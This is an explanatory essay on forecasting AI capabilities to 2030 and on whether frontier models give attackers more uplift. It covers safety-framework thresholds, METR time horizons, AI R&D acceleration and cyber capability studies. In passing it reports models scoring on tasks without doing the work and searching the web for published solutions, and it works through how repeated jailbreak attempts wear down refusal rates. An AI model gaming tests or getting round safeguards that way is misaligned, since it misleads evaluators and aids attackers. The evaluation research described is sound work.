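# AI capability forecasts to 2030 and whether coming models will help attackers more than today's

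## What it means for a model to help an attacker, and when the help is serious

Large language models learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and this is enough for them to answer questions, write software and carry out long instructions. People who mean harm can use the same ability. Governments and developers worry most about two kinds of misuse: breaking into computer systems, and making biological or chemical weapons. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy that tied its precautions to what its models could do. Other developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) followed with similar policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve of these documents. Most of them contain capability thresholds, levels of ability set in advance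 at which the developer has to apply stronger safeguards.

Forecasting whether models will help attackers more in the next few years than they do today requires a definition of help. The obvious definitions conflict, and sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same model on the same day.

### Reasoning models and long tasks

Unlike an ordinary language model, which begins its answer at once, a reasoning model first writes out its working, often at great length, trying an approach, checking it and starting again if it fails. Developers train models to do this largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers. OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), links a faster pace of releases to these methods, which "can unlock new capabilities without as much training"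 as earlier ones.

Tools matter as much. Software around the model passes its commands to a computer and returns the output, so the model can run a program, read the error message and decide what to do next.

Making a model more reliable at each step helps most on tasks with many steps, because errors compound. If an attack takes 32 steps that must all succeed, and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it finishes about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.034). If the model can also detect a failed step and retry it once at the same odds, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole attack about 72% of the time. Retrying would help less in a real attack, because some failures alert the defender, and a model that failed a step because it lacked knowledge will probably fail it again.

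The number 32 comes from a cyber range, a simulated company network on which researchers test multi-step attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites gains of up to 59% on that range when testers raised the token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write during an attempt) from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. So how well a model attacks depends partly on how much computing someone is willing to buy. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* includes a remark that the ability to work for extended periods drives the risk, but also a concession that any defended environment would catch such brute-force attempts "pretty easily".

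### Uplift, and what to compare it with

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the best alternative. If a share *p₁* of people succeed with the model and a share *p₀* without it, uplift is either the ratio *p₁/p₀* or the difference *p₁ − p₀*. The task and success rates below are invented.

| Who attempts it | Internet search only | Older model | Skilled human helper | New model |
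|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| Expert | 50% | 58% | 60% | 65% |
| Organised group | 85% | 87% | 88% | 88% |

Compared with internet search, the new model triples the novice's chance of success, a gain of 4 percentage points. It multiplies the expert's chance by only 1.3, but that is a gain of 15 points. Which gain matters more depends on how many people try. With the model, a thousand novices would succeed 40 more times, and twenty experts would succeed 3 more times.

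The result changes again with a different baseline. The novice gains only one point over the older model and does far worse than with a skilled human helper. The organised group gains nothing over hiring such a helper, which it can probably afford. But success rates don't measure time, which may matter more to this group. A group that succeeds at the same rate in a tenth of the time can attack ten times as many targets.

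A baseline that moves with the technology can hide a large increase made in small steps. If each of five successive models raises attackers' success rate by a quarter over its predecessor, no single release looks alarming, but the fifth leaves attackers three times as successful as they were at the start. A developer can avoid this by fixing the baseline at some past date. A moving baseline is still right for other purposes. SecurityBrief UK describes a draft scale on which Anthropic rates techniques for getting round safeguards, using the software flaw Log4Shell as an illustration. A model that found the flaw before its disclosure would have helped attackers greatly, but one that finds it now gives them nothing, since ordinary scanners find it too.

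### What a model can do, what an attacker can get, and what harm follows

Latent capability is what a model can do when its safeguards are off and it has good tools and enough computing power. Developers try to measure this in dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

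Accessible help is the help an attacker can actually get, given a model's safeguards, price and terms of release. It can fall while latent capability rises. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model, Astra, that is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Astra also refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to talk it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. An attacker with an ordinary account could therefore have found Astra less useful than its predecessor.

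The refusal rate somewhat overstates how well the safeguards work, since attackers can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because attempts are not independent and OpenAI adds filters and account monitoring that may stop a persistent user before the tenth try.

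Access can also differ between users of one model, even though the model's abilities are the same. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic introduced filters against requests for help with biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not cover its contractors' conversations until April 2026.

The amount of harm that results also depends on how many people want to attack, whether they can do the parts a model cannot do for them (laboratory work, for instance), and what defenders do in the meantime. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. If the software's owners get it a few months before attackers do, the number of successful attacks may fall even though every attacker is better equipped than before.

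Whether the next models will help attackers more therefore has at least three answers, one each for latent capability, accessible help and harm. Latent capability will almost certainly increase, because developers build new models to be more capable and the skills of a good programmer or biologist overlap with those of a dangerous one. Accessible help may not increase on the day a model is released, but may increase a year later, once other developers have released something similar with weaker safeguards or none. Nobody can determine from the model itself whether harm will increase.

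### The thresholds in force in late 2026

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, distinguishes weapons that already exist in some form from novel ones. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, which its *Frontier Safety Framework* defined in 2025 as levels at which, without countermeasures, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind sets these levels by tracing the main foreseeable routes to such harm and identifying the smallest set of abilities a model would need.

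In the table, a "zero-day exploit" is a working way to abuse a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A "hardened target" is a system whose owners have made an effort to protect it.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must make possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
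| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or nobody (the model works through connected equipment) | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological one without human intervention | Not stated |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Individuals or groups with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and then deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
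| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and deploying a weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Not stated | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them end to end against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws | Not stated |
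| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Nobody (the model works alone) | Zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, cyber (2025 wording) | Not stated | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

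For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's lower level concerns a "novice" who is roughly equivalent to the science graduate in Anthropic's example, rather than a layman. OpenAI's High level is met when that person can create the threat, whereas Anthropic also includes deployment, which is a separate and possibly harder problem. At the upper level, OpenAI considers an expert who becomes able to do something new, while Anthropic considers a funded team that no longer needs a rare specialist, and weapons whose consequences could equal or exceed those of COVID-19. Google DeepMind groups chemical and biological weapons with radiological and nuclear ones. In April 2026 it also added Tracked Capability Levels in some fields, according to an update to its account of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025).

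Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. An earlier version described the worrying cyber abilities but left the exact threshold open. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the category, and Anterola and colleagues criticise this change for leaving the question unresolved. Their criticism applies only to that policy. Anthropic does sort models into tiers for cyber offence in a separate document, which it wrote to comply with California law.

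The companies also define serious harm differently, and OpenAI's definition varies between its own documents. In the *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet its legal obligations, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Yet its upper two tiers for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical descriptions almost word for word. OpenAI now pairs nearly the same descriptions of ability with dollar thresholds that differ at least a hundredfold, which suggests that it didn't derive the descriptions from the amount of harm.

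Anterola and colleagues tried to convert the thresholds into a common unit, expected harm per year, but the conversion fails in places. They judge that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's cyber level describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's level is defined by what the model can do, so it is enough to demonstrate that the model can break into a reasonably hardened network on its own. Google DeepMind's level is defined by real-world effects, so the company would also have to show that the ability adds severe harm beyond what attackers manage without generative AI. A model can therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even when no one disputes the facts. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies.

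Two more obstacles come from what the thresholds leave out. None of the cyber thresholds specifies a token budget, so a model may fall below the line when tested with few tokens and above it when tested with many. The thresholds also leave out how the developer releases the model, which affects the expected harm. The same model could be unacceptable with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, but tolerable if only vetted customers can use it. Anterola and colleagues do not propose a numerical threshold for biological weapons because they find the evidence too thin.

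Stelling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its framework used words like "severe" without any measurable condition. Several companies have since rewritten their documents, so the individual scores are out of date, but the criticism of undefined words like "severe" still applies.

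### Crossing a threshold and failing to rule it out

Showing that a model has crossed a threshold requires demonstrating the ability, for example with a working exploit or with novices who succeed with the model's help where others fail. Ruling this out requires showing that no attacker could get the ability from the model with reasonable effort. In a wide range of cases neither can be shown, and it can remain unclear for a long time whether a model has crossed the threshold.

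Small tests make the region wider. If a model fails all ten attempts at a long attack, the range for its true success rate still extends up to 31% by the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to compute a 95% range from a few trials. Bringing the upper end under 1% would take nearly 370 failures in a row. Anterola and colleagues cite an actual result of two successes in ten, which gives a range of 3% to 56%. They propose that stronger safeguards should start once the lower end of the range rises above zero, so that a single lucky run does not trigger them. But with this method, one success is enough to raise the lower end above zero, so a single lucky run would trigger them.

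On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI tightened security and paused some of the work. On 1 September it announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. By then Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploit writing, but OpenAI distrusted the result because the model might have seen the answers in training. The company built a new test from recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

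That settles the question about as firmly as such questions can be settled, though "many" critical systems in the definition still leaves room for judgement. This was possible because the cyber threshold describes what a model does alone. The lower thresholds for biological and chemical weapons describe how much a model's help adds to what a person would have achieved otherwise. No automated test can measure this directly, and nobody will run the full experiment.

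Developers have therefore acted while still uncertain how much their models help attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards for a new model and called the step precautionary. It later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic science training. By August 2026, Webull reported, the company was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for significant help with such weapons, which does not mean it had established that they had. Anthropic is now also uncertain about sophisticated users. It considers its 2025 models to have been well below the level at which they could help such users with dangerous biological research, but WDBO quotes it as saying that for its current models "the evidence is no longer certain".

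OpenAI likewise treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot show that the model is under it. This is a sensible safety rule, but it makes the crossing hard to date. A cautious developer's announcement may come well before the model has the ability, while a demonstration comes after, since the model had the ability before anyone thought of the right test. For Astra, the announcement and the demonstration were 25 days apart. For help to novices with biological weapons, at least fifteen months passed between the first loss of confidence and a company policy that still rested on an assumption, and no forecast of a month in between could be shown to be wrong. Thresholds can also change, as when Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026.

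## How fast general capability is growing, and what the trend implies to 2030

Forecasters can estimate how fast models in general are improving, even though nobody can name the month in which a model will cross a threshold. The most widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It tracks general ability, mostly at software work, and does not measure harm. It is relevant to misuse because a long attack, like a long software project, has many steps that depend on earlier ones.

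### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. They measured length by the time a skilled person needs because that strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. In its announcement of the paper, METR (2025) explained that models seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with single steps.

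The measurement uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. A model with tools then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got a passing score without doing the work.

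METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where *t* is the task's length in human time, *b* sets how steeply success falls, and *H* is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* = *H*. The 80% horizon is always shorter. With *b* = 0.86, a value chosen here for illustration, it is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model that completes half of all 27-hour tasks would complete four in five tasks of about 5.4 hours. An attacker who can retry cheaply and unnoticed cares about the 50% figure or an even lower one. An attacker with a single chance cares about 80% or more.

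A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon as first measured, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster, so two hours in METR's suite may correspond to less than two hours of a regular employee's work.

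### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was then about an hour. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. The first five rows of the table come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last comes from an essay by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR.

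| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

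The ranges widen because METR needs enough tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time, and by early 2026 few such tasks remained. People had been timed on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR estimated the lengths of the others. With so few long tasks, statistical details began to affect the results. METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

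*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds new, harder tasks to improve measurement at the top of the scale. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

The old and new figures are not fully consistent. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months throughout 2026, a horizon of 27 hours in November would mean one of about 4.3 hours in early February, but the old suite put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Either growth was slower than that for part of the year, or the new tasks are harder for models than old tasks of the same nominal length. The second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the gap, because changing the tasks has changed the estimates before. When METR enlarged its suite in January, the estimated doubling time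 fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the trend since 2024. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one GPT-4 version fell by more than half.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and distort the doubling time too.

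Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimates from data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for a model, and finds that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. Models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so part of the growth in those two years required little added ability, unlike the growth since then. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. On that view, a straight line on METR's chart shows that models are improving, but its slope doesn't measure how fast their underlying ability is growing.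 Lewis is right about the general point, but a forecaster who wants to know when models will finish week-long tasks needs only the horizon itself.

### What the trend gives if it continues

If the doubling time *D* stays constant, the horizon at time *t* is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D)

where *H₀* is the horizon at the starting date *t₀*. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a model needs log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours, and about 6.2 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

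| Horizon | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year | October 2028 | July 2030 |

An error in the starting value matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon in November 2026 were 2.3 times lower than 27 hours, each date in the first column would be a little over four months later, and each date in the second a little over eight months later. Switching between the two doubling times changes the date when the horizon reaches a working year by 21 months.

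By the end of 2030, the slower rate in the table gives tasks of nearly two working years, and the faster rate gives tasks of about 180 working years. One reason to treat these figures as arithmetic rather than a prediction is that nobody has a set of self-contained 180-year tasks to test a model on. The formula extends a trend measured on tasks that take minutes to days to tasks that take months and years.

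Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doubts that the time horizon is still a meaningful measure for tasks that long. A month-long job can sensibly be split among five people, whereas a one-hour debugging job can't, because each action depends on everything before it. Projects of several person-years are nearly always made up of many smaller jobs. If all large projects could be fully split up, a model that reliably did 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size by giving pieces to copies of itself, and its time horizon would jump instead of doubling at the usual rate. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers can do without knowing the rest might itself be a two-month task. But it may work for many software projects, because models are cheap and will keep far more detailed records than any human team.

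The constant doubling time is also an assumption. METR prefers an exponential because it fit the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But a curve that later levels off looks the same early on as an exponential that doesn't, so the fit to past data doesn't show whether the trend will continue.

### How an earlier forecast fared

Cotra's record shows how hard it is even to score such a forecast. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because recent growth looked faster, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Seven weeks later Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours and had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true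 year-end figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone managed to measure it.

Whether the January or the March forecast was better depends on which tasks are used, and the old suite can no longer show which was right. Against November's 27 hours, the January forecast looks excellent and the March correction looks like an overreaction. But Cotra meant tasks like those in the old suite. If February's 12 hours had doubled every 3.6 months on that suite, the figure would have reached about 96 hours by the end of December, close to the March guess.

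Other forecasts of the pace have missed in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled good arguments for expecting a great expansion of reinforcement learning to produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Models didn't reach it, and the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than in the past but with no great jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. The best estimate is now considerably higher.

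### AI that speeds up AI research

That estimate comes from inside Anthropic, where a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

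The published part of the case rests on an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests. METR guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

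Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Public models alone would also support the view that Claude Mythos was a step up and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz points out that the steeper trend appears when the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

If capability is growing twice as fast as before, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates by how much. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If methods supply between half and two thirds of normal growth, and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments.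 If the two matter equally, so that output is the square root of labour times the square root of compute, then improving methods *x* times as fast with no extra compute takes *x*² times the labour. Allowing for a lower estimate of *x*, Cotra arrives at four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries run out sooner when people work faster, so the present figure might be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. This supports the calculation only weakly, because people judge their own speed badly and any figure from four to fifteen would have fit. Experiments so far measure something narrower. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the newer model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. That is a speed-up of 1.8 times on one task over a model from earlier the same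 year, and it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

### Will the pace rise or fall?

The argument for further acceleration is that better models do more research, which yields better models sooner. Cotra notes that naively extrapolating this feedback loop leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration over that period, though the analysis behind this finding is among the parts Anthropic redacted.

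In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved to much earlier dates for AI completely automating AI research, and became moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without additional compute. Some economists hold that research can go no faster than its scarcest input. A doubling of pace while compute grew as usual is evidence against the strict form of that view. But experiments may still become the constraint when researchers are 30 times as fast instead of ten, and some methods may prove useful only in training runs larger than anyone can yet afford.

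Reinforcement learning may also have delivered a gain that developers can't repeat. At first it used a small share of training compute, so developers could increase it tenfold at modest cost. Once it uses a large share, another tenfold increase means buying several times as many chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times steeper on three measures of ability, but no acceleration on a fourth. Longer reasoning, more computing per answer and other changes arrived in the same few months, so these data can't show how much of the steeper trend depends on continued growth in reinforcement learning.

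As of late 2026, a seven-month doubling time is the cautious case, not the central one. Every estimate for the period since 2024 is shorter. Greenblatt's estimate for 2024 alone is 185 days, and the others range from 89 to about 135 days. No published measurement yet shows the slowdown that a return to seven months would require. That slowdown could still happen before 2030, because even the largest companies would struggle to finance continued growth in compute at the recent rate.

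Forecast dates for the full automation of AI research vary more than the trend does. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which full automation happens during 2027. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa simplified the group's later forecasting model to eight parameters, and METR's *Notes* report that this version predicts 99% automation in about 2032. After the November report, forecast dates moved earlier again. Mowshowitz finds the measured speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who writes on AI forecasting, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Davidson is less confident of runaway acceleration than the AI Futures Project now appears to be. Forecasts made within a single year therefore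 range from 2027 to 2032, and the earliest rely heavily on evidence that the public can't see.

### Tasks a program can check and tasks it can't

All these trends come mainly from work with clear right answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from such tests with figures OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026. Some gap is expected, because real work is messier than METR's tasks, and METR itself warns against reading its horizons as lengths of ordinary office work. But a factor of 33 is large, equivalent to about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

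Other comparisons have found results in the same direction. METR showed software maintainers code that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

METR's November update includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers marked them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. The designs are improving, though. METR rates the best recent ones "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier they were clearly below it, so a design can evidently pass the bar without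 being useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because every result needs an expert's opinion and experts differ.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The way developers train reasoning models would produce such a gap, because reinforcement learning requires grading each attempt. A program that takes a minute to grade an attempt can grade 1,440 a day on one computer, and a developer can rent thousands of computers. But if grading depends on a week-long experiment, one laboratory bench can handle only 52 attempts a year.

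Hacking falls mostly on the quick side of this divide. A program can check whether an exploit gave access to a test machine, and the machine can be reset so the model can try again. Much of the skill also overlaps with ordinary programming, which AI developers train hardest because customers pay for it. METR's task suite already includes cybersecurity tasks, but time horizons for hacking alone need to be measured separately.

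Most laboratory judgement is slow for models to learn. When a culture fails to grow, the cause may be the temperature, a contaminated reagent or the way someone held a pipette, and nobody can tell which from the result alone. Experienced people often don't write down how they work it out. A model can learn what is in the literature, but few records pair a choice made at the bench with its outcome, and producing more takes staff, materials and time. Hacking ability should therefore rise faster than laboratory judgement as long as developers rely on automatic checks.

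Cyber operations and biology each include some tasks that a computer can check quickly and others that it can't. Staying unnoticed in a defended network, or deciding which of a hundred stolen files matters, takes judgement that can't be quickly checked. In biology, a computer can check tasks such as exam questions with known answers and some kinds of design work for which good simulations exist, and models may improve at these as fast as they do in software. Faster general progress could also narrow the gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks, either because skill carries over from the checkable ones or because researchers find a substitute for the automatic check.

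## Tests of hacking ability

Three separate groups have used METR's method to measure time horizons for hacking alone. They roughly agree that the horizon has lately been doubling every five or six months, but their estimates of how long a task a model could do at any given date differ widely. By spring 2026, the best models' time horizons had exceeded the longest tasks in one group's tests.

### Three series of time horizons

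The first series comes from *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), a self-funded hobby project by the software engineer Sean Peters. It combined 552 tasks from five collections, ranging from terminal commands that take a person one second to a competition puzzle that took the fastest team 25 hours. The length of task that the best models could solve half the time had doubled about every five months since 2019, reaching six minutes by mid-2025.

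Peters acknowledged several weaknesses. Only 40 of the tasks had times from real competitions, and Peters estimated the times for nearly all the others, often with help from an AI model. Each model tried each task only once, so chance greatly affected the results, and the small model o4-mini did better than the larger o3. Many of the puzzles were probably in the models' training data, and several times Peters caught a model searching the web for published solutions. In November 2025, while planning a bigger study with Jack Payne, Peters added that all the longer tasks were competition puzzles, which cover only a small part of what real attackers do.

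Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, followed in April 2026 with a study that used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study found these capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

The third series comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a private set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

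| | Peters | Lyptus Research | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success level | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Limit on each attempt | 15 or 25 uses of a tool, on the competition tasks | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Source of human times | Mostly estimates | Ten professionals | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest |
| An example of a horizon | 6 minutes (best models of mid-2025) | About 3 hours (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex) | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
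| Doubling time | About 5 months since 2019 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference in horizon length comes from the choice of success rate. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 80 minutes. That choice should affect the doubling time much less. AISI's November estimate was eight months at both success rates.

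The human completion times matter more. Growth from Peters's six-minute horizon in mid-2025 to Lyptus's three-hour horizon in February 2026 would require five doublings in at most ten months. No series has found growth that fast, so most of the gap must come from differences in how the two studies measured. Peters suspected a similar problem when the six-minute horizon was a tenth of METR's figure for software. The human times used to calculate it came from elite competition teams, who are probably much faster than the working professionals METR hired. A puzzle that takes such a team six minutes might take an ordinary professional an hour, and the same model would then seem to have a horizon ten times as long.

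Peters and Lyptus also disagree about the pace since 2019, mostly because of the oldest models. Peters finds one doubling every five months, and Lyptus one every 9.8 months. Lyptus puts GPT-2, released in 2019, at about 30 seconds. Working back from six minutes at Peters's rate puts it at well under a tenth of a second, which is shorter than any task in Peters's collection. Peters assumed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would score zero on every competition puzzle, which is reasonable but makes the trend line steeper. GPT-2's performance hardly matters for a forecast to 2030, and the two studies are much closer on the period since 2024.

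A fixed token limit probably makes growth look slower than it is. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare old and new models, but recent models gain the most from a higher one. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

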